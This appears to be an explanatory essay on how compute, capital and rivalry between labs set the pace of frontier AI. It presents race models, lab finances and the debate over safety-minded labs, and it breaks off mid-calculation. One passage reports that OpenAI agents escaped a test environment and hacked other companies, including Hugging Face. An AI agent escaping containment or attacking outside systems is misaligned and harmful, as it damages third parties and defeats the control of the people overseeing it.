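# How results, capital and competition drive the pace of frontier AI development

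## Frontier labs and the loop from results to capital to compute

A frontier lab is a company, or a unit of one, that develops AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Most of these models are large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can then write, reason, produce software and, increasingly, carry out long tasks by themselves as "agents". Building one requires scarce researchers and a great deal of compute, meaning the chips, data centers and electricity used to train and run models. Some labs can draw on the profits of a parent company's older business. Others depend heavily on investors and lenders, who judge what the next model may be worth largely by what the last one could do. In this cycle, the capital loop, one success tends to finance the next attempt. Several labs are in the loop at once, competing for the same money, chips and customers,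 and people have argued for years over whether that competition makes AI development more dangerous or less.

### Who the labs are and what they pay for

Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on the AI industry, estimates how much compute the largest developers use. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five of them and counts their chips in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia data-center chip.

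| Lab | Parent company | H100 equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | none | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet (Google) | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | none | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | SpaceX | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

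The order of the top two is close to a guess, and the situation has probably changed since. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware. They rent it from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Google is therefore both a supplier to Anthropic and a competitor. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab belong to companies that own huge numbers of chips, but they share those chips with recommendation systems and, at Google, with outside cloud customers. Together, the five labs probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

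Chinese developers trail these labs and spend far less on compute. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in a single year as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) combined. Z.ai also makes the strongest open-weight model at cyber tasks, meaning that anyone with enough compute can run its trained parameters. In October 2026, Epoch AI placed that model six to seven months behind the best closed models. Whether a developer half a year behind counts as "frontier" depends on the question. The five labs in the table matter most when asking who sets the pace, but the followers matter a good deal when asking who would catch up if those five slowed down.

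Labs use compute in two ways. R&D compute goes into experiments, data generation and training, while inference compute runs finished models for customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, and that most of its R&D compute in 2024 went into experiments rather than final training runs. Using press reports, Epoch AI also estimates that Anthropic spent roughly $9.7 billion in 2025, with $4.1 billion going to R&D compute, $2.7 billion to inference compute, and $2.9 billion to staff and everything else. This breakdown does not list safety effort (the money, compute, staff and time that a lab spends on making models less likely to cause harm) separately from the other items, which makes it hard to test the claim that labs skimp on safety under pressure.

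### The loop, one link at a time

A lab releases a model that does something earlier models could not. Customers subscribe, or investors decide that the next model will be worth more than they had thought, and either way the lab gets money. It spends the money on researchers and above all on compute, and uses both to try out ideas and train the next model. If that model is clearly stronger, the cycle repeats with larger sums.

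Anthropic's recent history illustrates each step of the loop. It released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, around when coding agents (systems that write, run and correct software with little supervision) became useful enough for demand to surge. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's run rate (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. In April the company signed deals with Amazon and Google for gigawatts of new capacity, and by May it had agreed to rent an entire data center from xAI, a competitor, according to Epoch AI. You and Bye call this pattern the "compute feedback loop".

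*A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief financial officer (Friar, 2026), describes the same cycle. Compute powers research, research yields stronger models, stronger models lead to better products and wider adoption, and the resulting revenue pays for more compute. As evidence, Friar reports that OpenAI's compute, measured in electrical power, grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, while its annualized revenue grew from $2 billion to $6 billion to more than $20 billion. Both roughly tripled each year, and Friar concludes that more compute would have brought in customers faster. That may be right, but three pairs of numbers cannot establish it, because a company whose sales triple for some other reason will also rent three times as many chips to serve its customers.

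Customers cover a growing share of the labs' compute costs. Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue in early 2025 and 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026, according to prospectus figures cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Planned construction still costs far more than the labs' current profits, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), so outside capital has to fill the gap.

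Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build. By the time its chips are running, the result that justified the order is several models old. Investors are therefore committing money based on a forecast, with the last result as their evidence. One example is the roughly $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases that Anthropic disclosed in November 2026, as reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

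Better models can speed up the loop without new investment, because they can accelerate the research that produces their successors and get more work out of existing chips. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) credits the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model with helping to cut the cost of serving its models by 20 percent. Rijo reports that Anthropic warned in its filing that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), interprets AI that builds better AI as the core of the company's business plan.

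### What counts as proof

Each turn of the loop requires convincing someone. Empirical validation is a demonstrated result that people take as proof that an approach works. Its four main kinds prove different things.

Benchmark scores are the quickest kind of result. A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models. One of the best known in 2024 was a public leaderboard where users judged which of two models answered a request better. It used the Elo system from chess, in which a model Δ points ahead should win with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−Δ/400)). In November 2024 OpenAI's best model led Google's by 37 points, which gave it about a 55 percent chance of winning any one comparison. The lead was small, yet Korinek and Vipra (2024) note in *Concentrating Intelligence* that OpenAI repeatedly released updates shortly after a rival had taken first place. A score can also depend on the software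 around the model. OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's result on the public tasks of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark from 13.3 to 38.3 percent by changing only that software.

People who distrust tests of AI models still take scientific results seriously, because nobody knew the answers beforehand. DeepMind built much of its reputation on scientific work such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins. It is less clear how much investors can learn from such results about whether customers will pay.

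Revenue settles that point, but it is slower evidence and mixes two causes. You and Bye separate progress, meaning better models, from diffusion, the gradual spread of a product to people who could already have used it. They argue that if models stopped improving tomorrow, revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while. Rising sales are therefore weak evidence that the newest model is a big step up. Comparing revenue across labs also takes some care, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

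Scaling trends are the odd case, since they concern models that nobody has built yet. A scaling law is a regular relation between compute and model performance. A language model in training tries to predict the next piece of text, and its average error, called the loss, falls along a smooth curve as compute grows. In its simplest form the curve is

L = a · C^(−b)

where L is the loss, C is the compute, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to the results of smaller models. If b were 0.05, ten times the compute would lower the loss by about 11 percent, and the next tenfold increase would take off another 11 percent of what remained. The gains get more expensive, but predictably so. A lab can train a series of small models, fit the curve, and tell an investor roughly where a model a hundred times larger should land.

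This let labs raise money on a forecast, but the forecast covered only the model's loss. Investors had to guess which abilities would appear at a given loss and whether anyone would pay for them.

### From 2019 to 2026

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. In March 2019 it set up a for-profit arm to raise outside capital. OpenAI (2019) explained that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, and that keeping up would take billions of dollars. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their money, with any excess going to the nonprofit. The new company had around 100 employees working on capabilities, safety and policy. It was not pursuing commercial products, and it hoped to build safe artificial general intelligence, AI able to do any cognitive task a person can, before working out how to earn a return. In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion, as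 Bass (2019) reported in *Microsoft Invests $1 Billion in Partnership With Elon Musk’s OpenAI*. By October, Vanian (2019) already considered that sum small in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*. The first large investment came before OpenAI had any significant revenue and before its researchers had published their scaling laws.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", published in 2020, gave a formula for what had been a hunch, that language models improve as they get larger. That year OpenAI also released GPT-3, which was much larger than GPT-2 but remained a niche product, earning at most tens of millions of dollars a year. In 2021, former OpenAI employees who disagreed with the company's increasingly commercial direction founded Anthropic.

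ChatGPT, released in late 2022, led to a sharp increase in spending on AI. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached $1 billion in 2023, and Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled that year. ChatGPT's success also attracted competitors. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, started xAI in March 2023, and 17 months later the company had a model in the top three of the public leaderboard. Korinek and Vipra described a market with one clear leader in September 2023, but by November 2024 they counted 16 labs with models better than the original GPT-4.

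For a while in 2025, people seemed to be the scarce input. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams* described pay packages for star researchers in the tens and hundreds of millions of dollars. Then the use of coding agents grew rapidly, and compute was short again. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI. In November 2026, Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion by listing its shares (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Earlier that month, it had reported slower growth and a return to operating losses (Nolan, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026).

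### Three things that people call a race

It is common to describe this whole history as a race, which runs together three processes that would respond to different remedies.

A lab can use its success to finance further growth even without competitors. If OpenAI had had no competitors in 2023, ChatGPT's revenue would still have paid for more chips, and a monopolist has good reason to keep spending when spending improves its product.

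Rivalry between labs adds to this when a lab moves sooner or spends more because another might get there first. The leaderboard releases look like an example. Labs also compete for investors. *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* describes a pitch based on having more compute than the competition. Racing, in the strict sense, means developing faster than the labs would jointly choose, because each gains from being ahead. Much ordinary competition is not racing in this sense. For example, OpenAI cut the price of one of its models by 80 percent in July 2026, which benefited customers but did not obviously make any lab develop faster.

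Rivalry between states involves different players from rivalry between labs. Goldman Sachs' *OpenAI's Sarah Friar on the investment needed to advance AI* summarizes Friar's remarks on the investment needed to give the United States an edge in AI. A pact among American labs would not bind Chinese developers, and a trade restriction on China would not stop American labs from competing with one another.

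Results, capital and competition overlap in practice. When Anthropic rents xAI's data center, it is spending the proceeds of its success and also paying a rival. But anyone who attributes the entire pace of AI development to competition will overestimate how much ending that competition would slow it.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement about competition and safety comes down to five questions.

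- Do demonstrated results bring in capital? OpenAI's first billion suggests that expectations can do it too, and if money flows regardless of results, a disappointing model will not slow anyone down.
- Does capital still buy capability? The compute that goes into training frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and more of it has consistently meant better performance, Epoch AI finds. A trend that steep needs ever larger sums to continue.
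- Does rivalry cut safety effort? OpenAI worried in 2019 about "a competitive race which would make it hard to prioritize safety" and said it would merge with a like-minded organization to avoid one. Others expect a careful lab at the frontier, or customers who punish failures, to pull standards up.
- How much speed does rivalry add to what success would have financed anyway? If the answer is "little", a lab that joins the frontier does little harm by joining, and one that leaves does little good.
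- Can rivals slow down together? In June 2026 Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown, provided that its global peers agreed and somebody could enforce it, as Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported. Mowshowitz takes the company's prospectus to mean that it will not slow down alone.

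## The case that competition makes development faster and less safe

Many of the people who build frontier models believe that competition pushes them to move too fast. On July 28, 2026, employees of several labs published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for tools that would let the whole field slow down together. They expect development to speed up once AI can do AI research, and they wrote that each company is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration" (full text in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). By the next day, more than 1,200 people had signed, including Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026).

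The letter is brief, but 70 signatories added public comments, which the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier*. Jon Wolverton, a senior software engineer at Google, wrote that the labs seem "constrained by competition to minimize their work on catastrophic risks". Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, but reported seeing how it "puts pressure on labs to cut corners on safety". Others wrote more about incentives than about what they had seen. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI argued that competition rewards whoever is willing to move fastest and accept the most risk. Chang Sun, also at OpenAI, worried about labs and countries rushing because they fear what the others will do.

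OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter and discussed the problem at greater length in September. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he calls "racing forward at all costs" absurd for anyone who takes the stakes seriously. He explains that OpenAI directs its research toward recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI, because this is "the only way to remain at the frontier", but he does not think that greatly accelerating such research is the right choice for the field as a whole. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic two days later, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

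The signatories know the incentives from the inside, but they are a small group, and the most worried employees were probably the most likely to sign. Mowshowitz cites a rough count that puts them at about 4 percent of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, ranging from 9.8 percent at Anthropic to 1.9 percent at Google. Their comments are decent evidence that labs feel pressure, but weak evidence of how much that pressure reduces safety work. Not all of them blamed rivals. Toby Scales of Google Cloud wrote of "the demands of capital markets", which could put pressure on a lab even if it had no competitors.

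### Two labs and one prize

A small example with invented numbers shows how two labs can end up in a race that neither wants. They compete for a prize worth 100, and each can either be careful or rush by skipping some safety work. If both are careful, each wins half the time, and there is a 5 percent risk of a disaster that destroys the prize. If only one rushes, it wins 80 percent of the time, and the risk rises to 15 percent. If both rush, each again wins half the time, but the risk rises to 30 percent.

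A lab's expected payoff is its chance of winning, times the chance that no disaster happens, times 100. Two careful labs get 0.5 × 0.95 × 100 = 47.5 each. The other payoffs follow in the same way:

| Payoff to this lab | Other lab is careful | Other lab rushes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This lab is careful | 47.5 | 17 |
| This lab rushes | 68 | 35 |

Rushing has the higher payoff in both columns, so both labs rush and get 35 each, when they could have had 47.5 each by being careful. Their odds of winning are no better than if both had been careful, and the risk of disaster is six times as high. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the term to the labs after the July letter. As *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out about a similar table, the order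 of the payoffs matters, not the exact numbers.

So far a disaster costs the labs nothing except the prize. Suppose that it also costs each of them a loss L, whichever lab caused it. If the other lab is careful, rushing pays as long as

68 − 0.15L > 47.5 − 0.05L

which is true when L is below 205. If the other lab rushes, rushing pays as long as

35 − 0.30L > 17 − 0.15L

which is true when L is below 120.

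The dilemma therefore remains when L is below 120. At L = 100, where each lab's loss from a disaster equals the value of the whole prize, both still rush, and each expects to get 5 instead of the 42.5 it would expect if both were careful. From 120 to 205 the game is chicken, in which each lab wants to rush only if the other does not. One of them may back down, but neither knows which. At L = 150 the balanced strategy is for each to rush 55 percent of the time, so both rush about 30 percent of the time. Above 205, each lab prefers to be careful whatever its rival does.

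A company cannot lose much more than it owns, so its L leaves out most of the harm that a catastrophe would do to other people. Its leaders, however, would be exposed to the catastrophe like everyone else. Someone who expects a disaster to kill all humans should put L far above twice the value of winning. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* has sliders that let readers enter their own estimate of the chance of doom, and much depends on such estimates. There is some historical support for the idea that shared danger restrains people. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) mentions, as one explanation of why so few countries have used biological weapons, that the user is quite likely to catch the disease too.

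*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) comes to the opposite conclusion. In its model, the catastrophe appears in every player's payoff and cancels out, so even an enormous disaster deters no one. This can happen in the two-lab example if one rushing lab is enough to raise the risk to the full 30 percent. A lab whose rival is rushing then gets 35 − 0.30L if it rushes too and 14 − 0.30L if it is careful. The expected loss is the same either way, so rushing is better by 21 however large L is. If both labs start out careful, L still matters, and neither wants to rush first once L is above 34. But each will rush as soon as it believes the other has started, which is the fear that Chang Sun described.

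How careful a lab is depends less on the size of the disaster than on how much of the risk the lab can remove by holding back. A lab that thinks someone else will cause the disaster anyway has little reason to be careful. Labs with several reckless rivals are more likely to think this than labs with one cautious rival.

The example is simplified in that the labs choose once, at the same time, and cannot respond to each other's choices. *Against racing to AGI* rejects the dilemma partly for this reason, arguing that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. It also argues that racing is more dangerous, and winning may be less valuable, than advocates of racing assume.

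### How a narrow lead makes the leader less safe

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman worked out a fuller version of the argument in *Racing to the precipice* (2013), two years before OpenAI was founded. In their model, each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the AI first. Its project then succeeds with probability s and ends in disaster with probability 1 − s. When µ is high, capability counts for more compared with risk-taking, so a team gains little by skimping on precautions.

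A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The runner-up can still win if it cuts its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to it, because that is the chance that its project succeeds. Staying in second place is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up will accept second place as long as

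s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ Δ/e

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is 1 or more. If it were any more careful, it would lose. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, its safety level is 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50 percent. Halving the lead raises the risk to 75 percent. With the original lead and an enmity of only 0.3, the leader could be completely safe without losing.

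This explains why additional teams add risk. The average gap between the best two of n teams is µ/(n + 1), so a crowded field usually has a runner-up close behind the leader. It also explains why information can be dangerous. With µ = 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know all capabilities |
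| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Teams are safest when they don't know any team's capability, including their own, and so can't tell whether the contest is close. If such a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth se more than a loss. The same cut adds a risk of ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one time in n. The two effects balance at s = µ/(en). A team that knows a rival is just behind it has a much stronger incentive to cut safety than one that doesn't know how close the contest is.

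Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research in 2013 was close to the case of complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. That is much less true now that labs publish scores on the same benchmarks, and the results that persuade investors also show each lab roughly how far ahead or behind it is. OpenAI's leaderboard releases are consistent with a lab that watches its lead.

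Both results have exceptions. When each team knows only its own capability, a team takes risks only if its capability is low. The most capable of many teams is rarely weak, so at high values of µ, more teams make the outcome safer. With µ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 3.0 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five. When µ and enmity are both low, full public information can be safer than private information. Other models are more favorable to openness. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, describes one by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slow pace.

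The model's biggest assumption is that a team's score is its capability minus its safety, so every precaution reduces speed at a fixed rate. The model also assumes a single race with a single winner, equal enmity between all teams, and a disaster that wipes out the value for everyone. Enmity, e, can represent commercial rivalry as well as dislike. In a market with room for several profitable companies, a rival's success is much less bad than a disaster, so e is low and the pressure on the leader is weaker.

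Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, use this model to test a remedy. Under a windfall clause, labs promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits, which narrows the gap between winning and losing. If they pledge half of the prize, and each lab regards the donations as 40 percent as bad as a disaster because the money goes to causes it only partly supports, the effective enmity falls to 0.625 times its original value. A leader that is 0.3 ahead, with an original enmity of 0.6, would then raise its safety from 0.5 to 0.8, even though the number of teams and their ability stay the same. In this model, much of the danger comes from how much worse losing is than winning.

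The labs in these models all calculate their best move, which real companies may not do. Han and colleagues dropped that assumption in a series of papers from 2019 to 2021. Their firms learn from one another, and successful behavior spreads as it does in evolution. According to Bova and colleagues' summary, these firms often ignore safety norms to try to beat their rivals unless a policy gives them a reason not to. The pressure to skimp on safety therefore exists even when labs aren't perfectly rational, as long as unsafe firms get ahead.

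### Speed and safety from one pool of resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. A firm that spends more on speed has a better chance of being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). Spending on safety lowers the risk of "doom", a catastrophe that harms everyone, but delays AGI's arrival.

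Their first result is that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms makes the industry as a whole move faster and spend less on safety. Each firm has more rivals to outrun, so it spends a larger share of its resources on speed. This raises the risk that AGI brings doom when it arrives. Armstrong and colleagues also found that more teams usually mean more danger, but because a larger field tends to have a closer runner-up. The two setups are quite different, so their agreement makes the conclusion somewhat more credible, though both assume that greater safety means slower development.

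The second result is that above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains that they do this because "other firms are racing" (UChicago Harris, 2026). A firm that drops out would suffer just as much from a catastrophe as one that stays in, so it may as well stay in and try to win.

Adding a third lab to the two-lab example shows the logic, although the numbers are not from the paper. If the loss L is 100, two rushing labs each expect 35 − 30 = 5. If a third lab also rushes and the risk stays at 30 percent, which is a generous assumption, each lab wins only a third of the time and expects 23.3 − 30 = −6.7. All three would be better off if nobody built the technology. But a lab that quits leaves the other two rushing and lowers its own expected payoff to −30, so it stays. Each new lab reduces every lab's chance at the prize without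 reducing its exposure to disaster.

This may help explain why the leaders of AI companies warn about catastrophe while investing billions in the technology, even if their warnings are sincere. Their public calls for rules may also be self-interested. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support industry-wide rules because shared limits relieve them of the pressure to keep up with rivals. A lab can therefore want all labs to slow down and still refuse to slow down first. This is a reason to read the July letter, which both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed, as partly a statement of business interest.

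The third result matters most for the capital loop because it covers what happens when every firm gets more resources. AGI always arrives sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom depends on the number of firms. Below the critical market size, more resources can make AGI safer, since each firm has room to spend on safety as well as speed, while above it they make AGI more dangerous. A plausible reason is that firms in the larger market are trying to escape a loss, which comes closer as their rivals also get richer and faster, so winning becomes more urgent.

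So the same funding could be good or bad for safety, depending on how many labs receive it. If the present industry is above the critical size, each large funding round makes AGI both earlier and more dangerous. If it is below, cutting the labs off from capital or chips would delay AGI but could still make it more dangerous when it arrives. It is hard to know which is true, because the answer depends on what the firms think winning is worth and how much they would lose in a catastrophe, and company accounts don't show either. Even the number of firms depends on whether one counts the developers that trail the leaders.

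The fragmentation result needs some care when applied to actual history, because it assumes a fixed pool of resources divided among more firms, while real newcomers usually bring money of their own. When Elon Musk started xAI, some of its researchers and chips would otherwise have gone to other labs, but much of its capital probably would not have. Such an entrant increases both the number of competitors and the total resources. In the model both changes bring AGI sooner, which supports the claim about speed. The effect on risk is less clear, because extra resources can offset part of the harm from fragmentation when firms are few.

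Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues use their model to examine three possible remedies: mergers, a cautious public project that joins the race, and a credible commitment by one firm to go slower, which should lead its rivals to slow down too. They find that each improves welfare in some circumstances but not in others, so someone can accept their account of the problem without favoring any particular policy.

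### The objection that these are models without data

These conclusions come from models, not from observing labs. The modelers chose the payoffs and the rules, so a skeptic can say that those choices determined the results. Putting numbers into a model does not by itself answer this objection. Gan calibrates a model but describes the inputs as an illustrative scenario, not as estimates.

Still, the models show that a dangerous race can happen even if nobody is greedy, careless or badly informed. It is enough that being first is valuable, caution slows a lab down, and a lab bears only part of the harm it risks. The models also identify what would have to be false for the argument to fail, which the comments under the letter do not. They do not establish how large the effect is, because two models can have the same structure and the same equilibrium even if rivalry cuts safety spending by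 1 percent in one and by half in the other.

The premise that caution slows development is open to doubt. Pachocki, who is worried about the race, writes that progress on alignment, the work of getting AI to do what people want, has generally been closely tied to progress in AI itself. For example, learning from human feedback was key to training early AI assistants. Such research makes a model both safer and easier to sell, so a lab in a race has good reason to do it. The premise fits other safety work better, such as delaying a release for more testing or holding back a model that customers would pay for. Competition might therefore leave total safety spending about the same but shift it toward work that also improves the product.

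Another difficulty is Mowshowitz's argument that the labs are "massively underinvesting" in alignment even judged by their own interests. If he is right, part of the shortfall is a mistake that a lab without rivals could also make, and ending the race would not by itself correct it.

At least one lab has also slowed down on its own. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its CEO, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its own model training, Axios reported. In the dilemma version of the two-lab game, no lab ever does this. But the models cover disasters that harm everyone equally, while this incident embarrassed OpenAI in particular and gave it a private reason to stop. Labs may be fairly careful about accidents that people will trace back to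 them and much less careful about the shared catastrophe that worries the signatories. If so, a good record on small incidents would offer little reassurance about that larger risk.

If this view is right, a lab will spend less on safety when a rival gets close, and more when it has a comfortable lead or when coming second still brings a large reward. Experiments can test whether people act this way in a simulated race, and the labs' own records can show whether companies do. Neither test requires knowing how likely an AI catastrophe is.

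## The case for a safety-minded lab competing at the frontier

In the two-lab game, a lab that stays careful while its rival rushes halves the risk of disaster compared with both rushing, but it wins only one time in five. Anthropic is betting that a careful lab can do better by staying at the frontier, making money and getting its rivals to be more careful too. It calls this "a calculated bet" in a passage that the forum user kouteiheika quotes.

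Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is the main early statement of the reasoning, and Amodei has since added to it in essays and interviews. Together they make five claims: powerful AI will arrive whether or not any one lab abstains; its builders can make it more or less dangerous; safety research and influence over the industry both require frontier models; commercial success pays for those models; and rivals copy good practice.

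### If one lab abstained

Anthropic reasoned in 2023 that AI would probably keep improving as developers added compute, and that training was still cheap enough to leave plenty of room for growth. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) considered powerful AI so simple to create that it almost emerges by itself from data and computation, and he expected authoritarian states to keep developing it if democracies stopped.

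The claim that one company couldn't stop frontier development by abstaining is hard to fault, since several other labs would carry on. Anthropic has also tried a small version of abstaining. It trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The boom began anyway when OpenAI launched ChatGPT late that year, though Anthropic's restraint may have delayed it by some months.

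The belief that AI is coming anyway can fulfill itself. Each lab may be right that its own exit would change little, even though AI is coming only because all of them stay. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among colleagues who had accepted the race and just tried to make their own work safe. Yoshua Bengio repeats that remark in an open letter to AI researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). Two weeks earlier, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he had complained that the companies admit to catastrophic risks and then say they are locked in a race. Amodei recognizes that beliefs can work this way, and in the January essay he calls the conviction that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief".

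Anthropic's defenders can reply that the other labs would not stop if one lab stayed out. That is a fair reason for one lab to take part, but it does not justify refusing a joint slowdown. Each lab assumes that the others will keep going, and a joint slowdown would change that.

### Whether the builder matters

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the odds of AI development going well can change, unlike those of a dice roll. They depend on the safeguards, how carefully developers train a model, how well they understand its inner workings, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

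How much a careful builder matters depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. Anthropic described three possibilities in 2023. In the optimistic case, existing techniques are nearly sufficient, so even a careless builder would probably avoid catastrophe. In the pessimistic case, nobody can reliably control a system much smarter than people, so even a careful builder would fail. Anthropic's job would then be to gather evidence of this and raise the alarm. In the intermediate case, the problem is serious but solvable with enough work, and a careful builder makes the most difference.

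Anthropic promised to act as though the pessimistic case might be true until it had good evidence otherwise. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, judges the company by that promise and concludes that prospective employees should treat it as an ordinary frontier lab. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, is kinder to the people there but doubts that the company can escape competitive pressure. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he writes that competition makes every frontier company underinvest in safety, and that Anthropic has avoided an incident as bad as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck. If he is right, whether labs race at all may matter much more than how careful any one lab is.

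Amodei answers that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but the company would be making that judgment about its own main source of income.

### Frontier models and the money to train them

Anthropic gave four reasons in 2023 for doing safety research on the largest models. The most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models, including Constitutional AI, in which a model helps to train itself according to written principles. Researchers need to see how well methods keep working as models grow. If large models are very dangerous, proving it will require research on large models.

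Three years of progress have made this claim more convincing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compares studying alignment in the models of 2023 to studying human psychology with experiments on bacteria, and calls current models a gold mine. But this also weakens the case for hurrying to the next model, since researchers evidently still have plenty to learn from today's models. Researchers also don't have to work for a lab that builds frontier models to study them, provided that some lab grants access. Anthropic replies that research alone is not enough, and that somebody has to build an organization that can quickly put the latest findings into real products.

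Competing at the frontier is also expensive. *Core views* has little on this, and Matuschak objects in a page of reading notes, *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, that it never discusses the incentives of the founders, funders or staff, all of whom would gain from going faster. Amodei now describes commercial success as part of the plan. Given the sums involved, it is hard to see an alternative to commercial success for anyone who wants to train such models. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop AI that is safe by design, and in October 2026 he reported that Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to it. That is about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent on R&D compute in 2025, although Bengio plans to secure billions more.

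The most awkward part of the argument is that the results that fund a careful lab's research also help its competitors raise capital. When Anthropic shows that businesses will pay for coding agents, investors in every lab learn this too. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post, Anthropic's leaders early on gave investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models. It later released Claude 3 Opus and successors that it described as advancing the frontier. Staying second would have been difficult to sustain, because customers and investors pay most for the best model.

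Amodei admits that although a leading lab can pull its rivals upward with more force, "being ahead also accelerates the field". He defends Anthropic by saying it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Outsiders can't easily tell how large these sacrifices were, because a product that a company delays or never sells leaves little trace in its accounts.

### Why so much depends on copying

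Some invented numbers show how little a careful lab achieves through its own models alone. Suppose that without it, the risk of disaster is 30 percent. If it joins, it has a one-in-four chance of building the decisive system, and in that case the risk is 20 percent. Its presence also changes the risk at the other labs, adding a percentage points because they hurry and removing k points because they copy its precautions. The overall risk in percent is then

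0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × (30 + a − k) = 27.5 + 0.75(a − k)

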